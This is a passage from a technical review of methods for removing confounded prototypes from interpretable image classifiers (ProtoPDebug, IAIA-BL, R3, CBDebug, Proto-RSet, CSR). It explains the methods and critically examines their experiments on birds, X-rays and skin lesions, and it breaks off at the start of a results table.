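Suppose a blue square appears in every training photograph of a crested auklet and in no photograph of another species. ProtoPNet's clustering and separation losses then both favour a prototype that matches the square. Deleting the prototype doesn't remove the square from the photographs, so further training can move another auklet prototype to it.

The developer could instead freeze the remaining prototypes and refit only the final weights. This would stop any of them from moving to the square, but they may be useless, since training did little to make the network learn anything else about auklets. In one test by Bontempelli and colleagues, both of a species' prototypes matched the square, so deleting them would have left the species with none. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the two prototypes apart, one still matched the square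 and the other matched something irrelevant.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, found that a post-hoc CBM also went back to relying on the background after retraining. They trained it on Waterbirds, a dataset in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. At first, "forest" and "tree" were among the five most important concepts for landbirds. After users removed background concepts and the researchers retrained the model on the same photographs, "bamboo" was in the top five instead.

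### How ProtoPDebug works

ProtoPDebug starts with a trained ProtoPNet and repeats these steps:

1. For each prototype, the software finds the training photographs that match it best and highlights the matching area in each.
2. A person judges the highlighted areas. If an area shows a confounder, the software cuts it out and adds it to a set of forbidden examples. If it shows a particularly good feature, the person can add it to a set of valid examples.
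3. The software fine-tunes the network with two additional losses, one for each set.
4. The person inspects the new prototypes and stops when none of them shows a confounder.

The person can forbid a cut-out for one class or for all of them. Snow, for example, may be good evidence that a photograph shows winter but not that it shows a wolf.

The two losses use ProtoPNet's similarity score, written s here. For each class y, the forgetting loss compares the class's prototypes p with its forbidden cut-outs f, and the remembering loss compares them with its valid cut-outs g:

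forgetting loss = (1/v) × Σ_y max s(p, f)

remembering loss = −(1/v) × Σ_y min s(p, g)

Here v is the number of classes, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all pairs of a prototype and a cut-out. Fine-tuning minimises the ordinary ProtoPNet loss plus a weighted sum of these two terms.

The forgetting loss uses the maximum because a single strong match with a confounder is enough to mislead the network. Suppose a species has two prototypes and two forbidden cut-outs, with these similarities:

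| | Sky | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Prototype B | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The maximum similarity between a prototype and a forbidden cut-out is 6.0, for prototype A and the sky, so training first moves A away from the sky. Once that similarity is below 2.0, training moves prototype B away from the branch. If the maximum is low, every prototype is far from every forbidden cut-out. The average similarity would be only 2.2, and the network could reduce it by weakening the smaller matches while keeping most of the strong one.

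The remembering loss uses the minimum similarity across valid cut-outs so that training improves the weakest match. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as this similarity rises. With a maximum, one perfect match would be enough to minimize the loss, even if the network had forgotten every other valid feature.

A drawback of the remembering loss is that it pushes every prototype of a class to resemble every valid cut-out. If the cut-outs show a head and a wing, a prototype would have to lie between the two and might match neither well. Requiring only that each cut-out match at least one prototype would avoid this. The experiments barely test the problem, since Bontempelli and colleagues didn't use the remembering loss for birds and gave it a very small weight for X-rays.

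The forgetting loss acts mainly at short range. Because the similarity curve is so steep near zero, the loss pushes a prototype about 20 times harder at a squared distance of 0.01 from a forbidden cut-out than at a squared distance of 1. It pushes prototypes away from the cut-outs but not toward any particular target.

### Coloured squares, backgrounds and X-rays

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested ProtoPDebug on five bird species. They added a coloured square at a random position to every training photograph of three species, using a different colour for each species, and left the test photographs unchanged. They gave ProtoPDebug one example of each square before training. With this feedback, it matched the test performance of a ProtoPNet trained on photographs without squares.

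They compared it with the method from *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), in which a person marks the relevant pixels of an image and training penalises matches elsewhere. With three marked images, one per square, IAIA-BL did no better than an uncorrected ProtoPNet. Marking more images helped, but even with every image marked, IAIA-BL didn't match the network trained on clean photographs. The researchers chose the penalty's weight based on performance on the test photographs, which should have favoured IAIA-BL.

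However, planted squares are an ideal case for ProtoPDebug because one cut-out shows exactly what the confounder looks like in every photograph of the species, while real backgrounds vary much more. Even in this test, ProtoPDebug sometimes learned a prototype of water, which nobody had forbidden.

The second experiment used natural backgrounds. The researchers trained a ProtoPNet on images with backgrounds, then placed each test bird on the background of another species to find which species' recognition suffered most. They then trained on 20 of these species and corrected the prototypes of the five worst affected.

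In each round, ten laypeople recruited online looked at the highlighted areas and said whether each covered part of the bird or only background. The software forbade an area if at least 80% of them called it background. The participants took an average of 6 seconds per image and agreed with one another 96% of the time. They identified 19 of 97 areas as background in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third. Every prototype passed in the third round, because a prototype could have background among its weaker matches as long as its best match showed the bird.

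The table gives F1 scores for the five species:

| Species | ProtoPNet | After ProtoPDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Activation precision, the share of a prototype's strongest response that falls on the bird, rose from a reported average of 0.68 to 0.90. The individual values printed for the uncorrected network average 0.72, so the gain may be slightly smaller. The flycatcher and the violetear account for about four-fifths of the total gain.

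The five species had only ten prototypes in total, but each participant needed 9 to 15 minutes per round. Three rounds with ten people each therefore took 4.5 to 7.5 hours of work.

In the third experiment, the network had to tell chest X-rays of COVID patients from X-rays without any disease. The training set contained 250 positive and 7,390 negative images. Members of the researchers' own laboratory made the corrections, forbidding only obvious confounders such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body. The F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. Without the remembering loss in the last two rounds, it ended at 0.40.

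The corrected network still performed poorly. If F1 is averaged over both classes, as in the experiment with squares, tossing a coin would score about 0.49, not far below the corrected network, and labelling every test image COVID would score 0.26, the same as the uncorrected network. Bontempelli and colleagues do report that the uncorrected network predicted COVID too often.

The researchers turned off projection in all these experiments because it tended to move prototypes back towards confounders. The prototypes were therefore not exact patches of training photographs, and people judged them by their best matches. A developer who wants real patches as prototypes would have to project them after the corrections and then inspect them again.

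### Why accuracy can rise or fall

In all three ProtoPDebug experiments, the confounder was either missing from the test images or a less reliable clue than in training. The test photographs had no squares in the first experiment and swapped backgrounds in the second. The X-ray test images came from different collections than the training images, so they were less likely to have the same telltale markings. No longer relying on the confounder could therefore only help, as long as the network learned a better clue.

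A confounder is still a useful clue on test photographs from the same source as the training photographs. If most albatrosses in both sets are at sea, a network that ignores the sea loses real information. Correcting the network can therefore lower its accuracy on these test photographs, even though it makes the network more reliable elsewhere.

In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) found such a loss on ordinary test photographs of all 200 bird species. Their method, interactive prototype revision, also pushes prototypes away from rejected examples, which they call antitypes. ProtoPDebug encodes a cut-out picture, but they store the rejected prototype's own list of numbers, so the penalty targets exactly what the prototype matched, including any influence from pixels outside the highlighted area.

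A program simulated the user by rejecting every prototype whose picture showed no part of the bird. On average, 206 of the 2,000 prototypes failed this test at the start, and none did after five rounds. The number of prototypes whose pictures overlapped the bird by at least 75% rose from 1,077 to 1,583. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.9%.

Gerstenberger and colleagues also tried removing the rejected prototypes and refitting the final weights. Accuracy was then 77.6%, not significantly different from the original. Deletion worked better here than in the auklet example because about nine-tenths of the prototypes showed at least part of a bird. However, deletion left all the prototypes that were partly on the background. The editing method in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) also avoids retraining the prototypes.

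The researchers emphasise that revision took only about 350 clicks, far less work than outlining the bird in about 6,000 training photographs. But that figure includes only rejections. A person would also have to look at the 2,000 prototypes in each of five rounds, which would take almost 17 hours at 6 seconds per prototype.

### Marking the relevant pixels

Barnett and colleagues developed IAIA-BL to help radiologists assess breast masses on mammograms. The network classifies a mass by its edge, which can be spiculated (with spikes radiating from it), indistinct or circumscribed (sharply defined). An ordinary ProtoPNet seemed accurate on this task but often relied on areas of the image unrelated to the mass.

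On 30 training images, a radiologist marked the part of the mass's edge that mattered. When a marked image showed a spiculated mass, the loss penalised spiculated prototypes for matching anything outside the marked area, and prototypes of the other two types for matching anything in the image. The other training images had only a box around the mass, and the loss penalised matches outside the box.

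On 78 test images, IAIA-BL reached an AUC of 0.951 for classifying the type of edge, compared with 0.911 for ProtoPNet and 0.947 for a standard network without prototypes. With so few images, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. IAIA-BL also averages the best 5% of a prototype's matches, while ProtoPNet uses only the best one, so the marked pixels may not explain the gain.

There is stronger evidence that the prototypes matched better places. On average, 94% of the pixels that matched most strongly were inside the mass, compared with 51% for ProtoPNet. The shares on the exact part of the edge that the radiologist had marked were much lower, at 41% and 24%.

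A mask excludes everything outside the marked area of an image, including confounders nobody has noticed, but it applies only to that image. Masks therefore suit experts who can mark a small set of images carefully. A forbidden cut-out applies to every image but excludes only what resembles it, so it suits a confounder that looks much the same each time, such as a watermark.

### Learning what people prefer

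*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) describes R3, a method that trains a second network on a small number of human ratings and then uses it to evaluate all the prototypes. Online workers rated heat maps from 1 to 5, mainly by how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird. The researchers used 500 rated images to train the second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two heat maps people would rate higher. It was right for 90% of pairs made from ratings it had not been trained on.

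R3 then changes the prototypes in two ways. It moves those with low predicted ratings towards similar patches that should score higher. A prototype on the background usually has only more background nearby, so R3 replaces the worst prototypes with randomly chosen patches that pass a minimum rating. Finally, it retrains the whole network with the ordinary ProtoPNet losses. The table shows the accuracy on ordinary bird photographs at each stage, in per cent:

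| Underlying network | Original ProtoPNet | After changing the prototypes | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 5 prototypes per species | 76.3 | 62.8 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19, 10 prototypes per species | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7 | 58.1 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 56.4 | 80.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 54.7 | 80.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 |
| All six combined | 82.9 | 70.5 | 84.4 |

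Accuracy drops sharply at first because the rest of the network is still tuned to the old prototypes. After retraining, five of the six networks were more accurate than before. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no lasting trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But they don't report a comparison with a ProtoPNet that received the same extra training without new prototypes, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

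Retraining didn't bring the old problems back, even though the final stage has no penalty for returning to the background. Activation precision averaged 73% at the start, 86% after the prototypes changed and 87% after retraining. This may be because the new prototypes start on the bird, and once they can separate the species there, the ordinary losses do little to move them. A confounder as strong as the planted squares might still draw them back.

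Each rating covers only one image, so a prototype that matches the head in one photograph and the wing in another could get high ratings for both. Li and colleagues also found that R3 left some duplicate prototypes.

### New confounders in place of the old

Training that moves prototypes away from one confounder can lead them to another. In the experiment with natural backgrounds, the sea appeared in a prototype of the black-footed albatross only after the first round of corrections. After their first round, Gerstenberger and colleagues counted between 38 and 77 prototypes that showed no part of a bird, and none of these showed the same patch as before. The forgetting loss seems to work as intended in these cases, but people have to keep checking until no new confounders appear.

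Enouen and Galhotra address the cause more directly by changing the training data so that the confounder no longer predicts the answer. Their method, CBDebug, measures how strongly each concept a person has rejected is present in every training photograph. It then gives more weight to photographs that break the usual link between these concepts and the answer.

Suppose the training set has 50 waterbirds, 45 of them on water, and 50 landbirds, 45 of them on land. If the labels were shuffled at random, each of the four combinations would have about 25 photographs. CBDebug therefore gives a waterbird on land a weight of 25/5 = 5 and a waterbird on water a weight of 25/45 = 0.56. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the type of bird. In practice, a small classifier estimates the weights, since the strength of a concept varies continuously. CBDebug also pastes or blends rejected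 backgrounds into photographs with low weights, which further weakens the link between background and bird.

Six people chose which concepts to remove from two kinds of model, PIP-Net and a post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a model handles worst. These are the averages on Waterbirds, in per cent:

| Correction | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
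|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 25.8 |
| Removing concepts | 74.4 | 13.9 |
| Removing concepts, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 51.9 |

On PIP-Net, ordinary retraining undid most of the small gain from removal, as one would expect if the network had relearned the background. ProtoPDebug, which was designed for ProtoPNet, made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it shows that the method's benefits don't automatically carry over to a newer network. CBDebug did best on PIP-Net. On the post-hoc CBM, its results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and weighting without the added backgrounds did slightly better.

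CBDebug can also lower average accuracy. In a test on CelebA, where a language model selected the concepts to remove, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the rare combinations occur in use and how serious mistakes on them are.

The weights only help if the training set contains exceptions to give more weight to. If every auklet photograph has a blue square, there are none, and CBDebug would have to rely on pasting squares into photographs of other birds.

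### Splitting a prototype

Some bad prototypes mix two useful features, such as a bird's head and its wing. Forbidding such a prototype could make the network lose both features. *Personalized Interpretability*, by a team that includes three of ProtoPDebug's developers, instead lets people split the prototype in PIP-Net. The user sorts the prototype's best-matching patches into two groups. The software then copies the prototype and trains each copy to match one group, leaving the rest of the image network unchanged.

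Automatically splitting the ten most mixed bird prototypes raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. In the user study, participants rated 88% of the bird prototypes they had split as more consistent than before, but they knew they were rating the results of their own corrections, which may have influenced their ratings. On the computer-drawn birds of FunnyBirds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

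### When the person is wrong

A mistake in a pixel mask directly affects only one training image, but a mistake in feedback that applies to every photograph affects them all. If someone mistakes a brown tail for a branch and forbids it for one species, the forgetting loss pushes all of that species' prototypes away from a useful feature. If the person forbids it for all species, the loss does the same to every prototype in the network.

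The 80% rule in the bird experiment protects against careless errors. If ten people each mistook an area for background 10% of the time, independently, the chance of at least eight making that mistake on the same area would be less than one in a million. But people often make the same mistake because a picture is misleading, and a vote offers little protection against that. The laboratory made its corrections to the X-rays without a comparable vote.

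The results for R3 show that poor feedback can reduce accuracy. With only 100 ratings, the reward model predicted people's preferences correctly for 70% of pairs, and the combined accuracy of the corrected networks was 77.7%, about 5 points lower than without correction. With 200 ratings, accuracy was still below that of the original networks, and it took 300 to match them.

A malicious user could do more harm by forbidding good features or marking a confounder as valid. Bontempelli and colleagues recommend giving only trusted people access to ProtoPDebug, but they did not test an attack. Developers could also keep the old version of the network and compare it with the new one on photographs with unusual backgrounds before accepting a correction. An ordinary test set would be less suitable, because a correct edit could lower the network's score and a new confounder could raise it.

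## Can a prototype be removed without retraining and without losing accuracy?

Developers can often remove a prototype without retraining the image network and lose almost no accuracy, as long as other prototypes supply similar evidence and their weights change to compensate. Proto-RSet, the editing method from Donnelly and colleagues' *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, finds the new weights within seconds and warns the user when it can't find suitable ones.

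Speed matters because the person who recognises a bad prototype is often a doctor or other expert who can't retrain a network. If a machine-learning specialist has to handle every correction, a few rounds can take days or weeks. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) calls human interaction arguably the hardest open problem in interpretable machine learning, and recommends showing users many good models instead of one.

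### Many models that are about equally good

Models that work in different ways can have nearly the same error rate on the same dataset. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, and according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), it occurs in a wide variety of datasets. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss is below a chosen limit, usually a little above the lowest possible loss. Someone who finds a fault in one model can search the set for another that lacks the fault and performs about as well.

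Finding the whole Rashomon set of a ProtoPNet is impractical because the image network has too many weights. Donnelly and colleagues therefore train one ProtoPNet in the usual way and then freeze everything except the final weights. The frozen network turns each photograph into a fixed list of similarity scores, so choosing the final weights becomes an ordinary logistic regression, which a computer can solve reliably.

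They also let each prototype count only towards its own class. Without this restriction, a network with 2,000 prototypes and 200 bird species has 400,000 final weights, and the method needs a table with one entry for every pair of weights. That makes 160 billion entries, or 640 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. With the restriction, there are 2,000 weights and the table takes up 16 megabytes. (Donnelly and colleagues print figures eight times as large, apparently because they counted bits as bytes.)

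### Removing a prototype from an ellipsoid

Let w* be the list of final weights with the lowest training loss. Near w*, the loss L of any other list w is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*).

H is the Hessian, the table mentioned above, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. The formula has no term for the slope because the slope is zero at the lowest point. If θ is the highest loss the developer permits, the acceptable weights are those for which

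(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − L(w*)).

These weights fill an ellipsoid centred on w*. With two prototypes it is an ellipse.

Suppose a class has two prototypes, the best weights are (1, 1), and H is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. If the first weight changes by a and the second by b, the loss rises by a² + ab + b². Here are three possible edits:

| Edit | New weights | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Set the first weight to zero | (0, 1) | 1 |
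| Set the first weight to zero and raise the second to 1.5 | (0, 1.5) | 0.75 |
| Set both weights to zero | (0, 0) | 3 |

If the developer permits a rise of 0.8, the user can remove the first prototype only if the second weight is raised to between about 1.28 and 1.72. A weight of 1.5 gives the smallest rise. If the limit were 0.7, no second weight would work, and Proto-RSet would warn that the user can't remove the first prototype.

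The second weight can compensate because of the ab term, which comes from the 1s in H. An entry like this is positive when two prototypes of the same class tend to match the same photographs. If they matched entirely different photographs, the entry would be zero and raising the second weight would only increase the loss. In a real bird network, removing one prototype of the least auklet raised the weight of another from 5.0 to 9.0.

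Removing a prototype means cutting the ellipsoid along the plane where that prototype's weight is zero. The cut surface is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can remove more prototypes the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the software gives its warning. The order of removals can matter. In the example, a limit of 0.8 lets the user remove either prototype but not both, so whichever one the user tries second triggers the warning.

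A user can also set a minimum weight for a prototype. This cuts off part of the ellipsoid and leaves a shape that is harder to work with, so Donnelly and colleagues apply these minimums only after all the removals.

The method works for any prototype network that adds up weighted similarity scores and converts the totals into class probabilities. It doesn't directly apply to a prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM), whose prototypes determine yes-or-no concepts instead of adding to class totals.

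### Removing 100 prototypes at random

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, with six image networks for each dataset. After training a ProtoPNet, they needed less than 20 minutes to compute the ellipsoid in all 18 cases. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one at a time, and compared the results with four other methods:

- Plain deletion sets a prototype's final weight to zero and changes nothing else.
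- Deletion with retraining also retrains the final weights, with a penalty on those of the deleted prototypes.
- Hard removal keeps the deleted weights at exactly zero and refits the others.
- ProtoPDebug retrains the network to keep its prototypes away from rejected examples.

Proto-RSet maintained or slightly improved test accuracy on all three datasets, and each removal took a few seconds at most. Deletion with retraining was often orders of magnitude slower. It also failed to remove the prototypes completely, because a penalty pushes a weight toward zero without forcing it to reach zero. The total weight left on "deleted" prototypes grew as the researchers deleted more of them.

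Donnelly and colleagues report the other methods' accuracy inconsistently. They write in the text that every alternative except hard removal lost accuracy, but in the caption of the accuracy graph they write that only deletion with retraining kept its accuracy comparable.

Hard removal and Proto-RSet probably both preserve accuracy. Hard removal finds the lowest training loss possible without the deleted prototypes, so no Proto-RSet edit can have a lower loss if both use the same loss function. Gerstenberger and colleagues also lost almost no accuracy when they refit the final weights after deletion, and in a later study with participants, deletion with retraining nearly matched Proto-RSet. Proto-RSet's main advantages over refitting are therefore its speed and its warnings, not higher accuracy.

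Random removal is also a fairly easy test. The bird networks were set up with 8 to 16 prototypes per species. Removing 100 prototypes across 200 species takes away an average of one for every two species, so most species keep several that can compensate. But a real confounder may affect most of the prototypes of one class, which leaves fewer good substitutes.

### Edits by 31 participants

Participants in the study removed prototypes from a network that seemed to rely on coloured squares added to its training photographs. Donnelly and colleagues added a square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and left the other 100 species unchanged. Each square was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the photograph and appeared in a random position. The validation and test photographs had no squares. The researchers then trained networks and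 chose one whose accuracy was much higher on training photographs than on validation photographs, which suggested that it relied on the squares.

Online participants then looked for prototypes that focused entirely on a square and removed them with Proto-RSet. The researchers applied the other methods to the same prototypes that each participant had removed. The table gives averages over 31 participants, with the standard deviation:

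| Method | Computing time in minutes | Change in validation accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Deletion with retraining | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Plain deletion did much worse than Proto-RSet, so adjusting the remaining weights clearly matters. The difference between Proto-RSet and deletion with retraining was too small to be meaningful. ProtoPDebug had the best average, but its results varied so much between participants that its 0.8-point gain could easily be due to chance. It produced a much less accurate network for some participants' removals.

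Proto-RSet needed 2.1 minutes of computing time, about one forty-fifth of what ProtoPDebug needed. That figure includes all the updates during a participant's session, while the researchers ran each of the other methods only once per participant. Participants took 33.6 minutes on average to produce a corrected network, so they spent most of that time looking at prototypes and deciding which to remove. If they looked at all 1,509 prototypes, they had just over a second for each, which may be enough to notice a bright square but not a subtle fault.

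Participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, although the researchers had identified only 27 as clearly confounded. The researchers counted a prototype only if the rectangle shown to the user and the prototype's three best matches all focused entirely on a square. Many of the other prototypes that participants removed may have partly covered a square, but some removals were mistakes.

The study also excluded 20 of the 51 people who finished, because these participants had either found fewer than three of the 27 clear cases or removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. Only four people earned the bonus for correcting all the errors within 30 minutes. The results show what Proto-RSet can do with reasonably good feedback, but most laypeople would probably miss some confounded prototypes even in this easy case.

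### What remains after the edits

Donnelly and colleagues also examined the networks that Proto-RSet and ProtoPDebug produced from the feedback of one participant who had found all 27 clear cases. They counted a prototype as confounded if a square covered most of its rectangle. Seven confounded prototypes remained with Proto-RSet and 21 with ProtoPDebug.

These counts are 0.5% of all prototypes for Proto-RSet and 6.3% for ProtoPDebug. The percentages exaggerate the difference because the ProtoPDebug network had only about 330 prototypes, calculated from these percentages, compared with about 1,400 for Proto-RSet. The participant had not marked the seven that Proto-RSet left, and another round could have removed them if the ellipsoid allowed it. With ProtoPDebug, a prototype can return to a square even after someone has rejected it. The feedback came from one person, so the counts might differ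 considerably for others.

The validation photographs had no squares, so accuracy should have risen if the network had stopped relying on squares and learned more about the birds. With Proto-RSet, accuracy fell slightly. Proto-RSet keeps the image features fixed, so the network can't learn anything new about birds. ProtoPDebug retrains the features, which worked well in Bontempelli and colleagues' smaller test with squares.

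Testing on clean validation photographs also can't show whether a square still misleads the edited network. The researchers could test this by pasting the rhinoceros auklet's orange square onto photographs of other species and counting how many the network classifies as auklets before and after the edits. A sharp drop would be direct evidence that the edits worked.

### How much the guarantee covers

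Proto-RSet does not guarantee that the network will stay accurate, even on the training set, because its calculation uses an approximation of the training loss. Donnelly and colleagues write that it does guarantee this, though the abstract of *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* limits the guarantee to the training set.

The approximation is exact only if the loss is quadratic in the weights. Logistic regression's loss isn't, so some weights inside the ellipsoid may exceed the permitted loss. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, measured this error for simpler models that predict from tables of data, such as medical records. They drew 10,000 sets of weights from each ellipsoid and calculated the exact loss for each set. An ellipsoid based only on the Hessian, like Proto-RSet's, contained more models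 that exceeded the permitted loss than one of the same size whose shape they had optimised further. The difference shrank as they raised the permitted loss.

Donnelly and colleagues don't report the same check for their networks, which have far more weights. A developer could easily calculate the exact training loss after each edit, since the similarity scores don't change.

Low loss doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as one of two species, and its probability for the right one falls from 51% to 49%. The loss for that photograph rises by only 0.04, but the answer changes from right to wrong. If this happened to one photograph in ten and the others stayed the same, the average loss would rise by 0.004 and accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points. So many borderline cases are unlikely, but the guarantee doesn't rule them out.

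The largest gap is between performance on the training photographs and performance on new ones. A prototype that matches a planted square greatly lowers the training loss but is useless on photographs without squares. A strict limit on training loss can therefore prevent a user from removing the prototypes that most need removing. To account for this, Donnelly and colleagues allowed a loss 20% above the minimum in the participant study, compared with 10% in their other experiments. They knew the training set was confounded because they had planted the squares, but a developer with an ordinary dataset wouldn't know how far to raise the limit.

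### A warning about a skin-lesion prototype

Donnelly and colleagues edited a ProtoPNet that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories, some benign and some malignant. They judged that ten of its 21 prototypes either didn't focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype, and they removed nine with Proto-RSet. Test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%, and the list of 12 remaining prototypes is much easier to read.

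When they tried to remove the tenth, Proto-RSet reported that no acceptable weights existed without it. To test the effect of ignoring this warning, they deleted the prototype from the original network, computed a new ellipsoid and repeated the other nine removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9%. The warning correctly indicated a large loss, but the tenth prototype may not have caused all of it, since all ten had been removed.

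Donnelly and colleagues chose the prototype for the tenth removal because it seemed confounded, yet they treat that removal as an unreasonable request that conflicted with the data. If the prototype matches something outside the lesion, such as a mark left by the camera, the loss of accuracy shows how heavily the network depends on that mark. The developer can't judge whether the prototype is medically useful from accuracy on test images with the same marks. In that case, a dermatologist might decide that the network is unsafe to use, with or without the prototype.

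A less worrying possibility is that the tenth prototype contains information about the lesion from outside the rectangle shown to the user, even if its picture shows only ordinary skin. A developer could test this by covering the lesion in some images and the surrounding skin in others, then checking which change lowers the prototype's score more.

The researchers were not acting as medical experts when they chose what to remove. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes changed. If an edit helped the network recognize harmless moles but made it miss a few more cancers, accuracy could rise even though the network had become more dangerous.

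### Adding substitutes for a prototype

When the existing prototypes can't replace one that the user wants to remove, the software can add candidates. It randomly selects patches from the training images, uses their internal vectors as new prototypes, computes a new ellipsoid and reapplies all the user's earlier removals. The image network stays the same, so this is much faster than training a new model.

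For the skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues added 25 random prototypes to the original 21. They then removed all ten of the original targets and nine new prototypes that showed mainly background. The network was left with 27 prototypes, and its test accuracy was 70.4%, the same as at the start. The earlier warning about the tenth target therefore applied only to the prototypes available at the time.

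The new prototypes need the same inspection as the old ones. More than a third of those added here were unsuitable, and the final list was more than twice as long as the researchers' earlier list of 12. Random sampling also works only if the frozen image features are informative enough. If training on coloured squares had left the network with poor features for an auklet's head, a new prototype taken from the head would be a weak substitute for the square.

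### When the image features are at fault

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* that methods which change only the final layer explore a small part of the possible models. Changing that layer's weights can't fix a concept detector that responds to the wrong feature. It can only reduce the detector's influence, as when a developer prunes a post-hoc CBM.

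Feng and colleagues instead train ten concept bottleneck models (CBMs) at once. The models share a frozen image network, but each has its own small set of trainable weights inside it, so the models can detect the same concept in different ways. Training penalises wrong concepts and wrong answers, and rewards the models for predicting different concept values for the same image. The researchers then keep the models whose loss on validation data is close to that of a reference model. Using validation data instead of training data reduces the risk of keeping a model that has memorised its training images, but it doesn't protect against a confounder that appears in both datasets.

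A user can choose the model whose reasons seem best. For example, one model relied heavily on "jungle" to recognise deer, while another with similar accuracy relied on it less. On the bird photographs, Feng and colleagues listed the ten most important concepts for each model they kept. The lists contained 63 different concepts, compared with 51 for models trained separately, each from a different random starting point.

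This gives the user more varied models than Proto-RSet does, but less control. The user can only choose from the models available, which may all share a fault, whereas Proto-RSet can set a particular prototype's weight to exactly zero. Differences between the models' concept values also don't show that any of the models has learned the right meaning. Feng and colleagues warn that people could pick a model because it gives the results they want, and recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance.

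## What happens to accuracy when doctors correct the prototypes?

When a doctor removed bad prototypes from a tuberculosis classifier, its score on ordinary test X-rays fell by 0.4 points, but its explanations pointed to the diseased area much more often. The classifier was a Concept-based Similarity Reasoning network (CSR), which Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) presented in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*. Every prototype in a CSR is named after a medical finding, such as "opacity" or "enlarged heart". A prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) also combines names with stored examples, but a CSR prototype stands for only one concept, and the network compares it with every patch of an image without segmenting the image first.

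### How CSR learns its prototypes

Huy and colleagues first train a concept model on images labelled with the findings they show. The labels don't need to include where the findings are. The model's convolutional layers turn an X-ray into a grid of cells, each with a list of numbers f(h, w). A further layer computes one number per cell for each finding k. These numbers form the finding's concept activation map, cam_k, which is high where the network detects evidence for the finding.

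The map is then used to extract a local concept vector from the X-ray:

v_k = Σ softmax(cam_k)(h, w) × f(h, w).

The softmax weights add up to 1, so v_k is a weighted average of the cells' lists. If one cell has nearly all the weight in the map for "pacemaker", v_k is almost identical to that cell's list.

A vector from one X-ray may not work on others. In one example, the local vector for a pacemaker failed to highlight pacemakers in new images. The second stage therefore learns prototypes that represent a finding across many images. A small network, the projector, converts the local vectors into a new space, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each finding has several prototypes because it can look different from one patient to the next. The similarity between a projected vector v and finding k is

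sim_k(v) = Σ_m q_m × cos(p_m, v),

where p_m are the finding's prototypes and the weights q_m favour those closest to v. Apart from a small margin, the contrastive loss is

−log [exp(λ sim_right(v)) / Σ_k exp(λ sim_k(v))].

The training loss pulls each vector towards the prototypes of its own finding and pushes it away from the others. A larger λ makes small differences in similarity have more effect on the predicted probabilities. For example, if there are two findings and a vector has a similarity of 0.8 to the right one and 0.5 to the other, the right finding gets a probability of 57% when λ is 1 and 95% when λ is 10.

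Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest local vector from a training image, so a doctor can look at that image. As in ProtoPNet, a prototype's score for a new X-ray is the highest value in its similarity map. Finally, the researchers train a simple classifier, such as a linear layer, to predict the disease from all the scores.

The tuberculosis model uses 100 prototypes for each of 14 findings. Its explanations show only the best match for each finding, so a doctor has at most 14 comparisons to check. But the other 99 prototypes for each finding also affect the diagnosis, and their graded scores can cause concept leakage.

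### Accuracy on three datasets

Huy and colleagues compared CSR with concept bottleneck models (CBMs) and part-prototype networks on two chest X-ray datasets, TBX11K and VinDr-CXR, and on skin images from ISIC. They measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare diseases count as much as common ones. The table shows the best result for each type of model, on a scale of 0 to 100.

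| Model | TBX11K | VinDr-CXR | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
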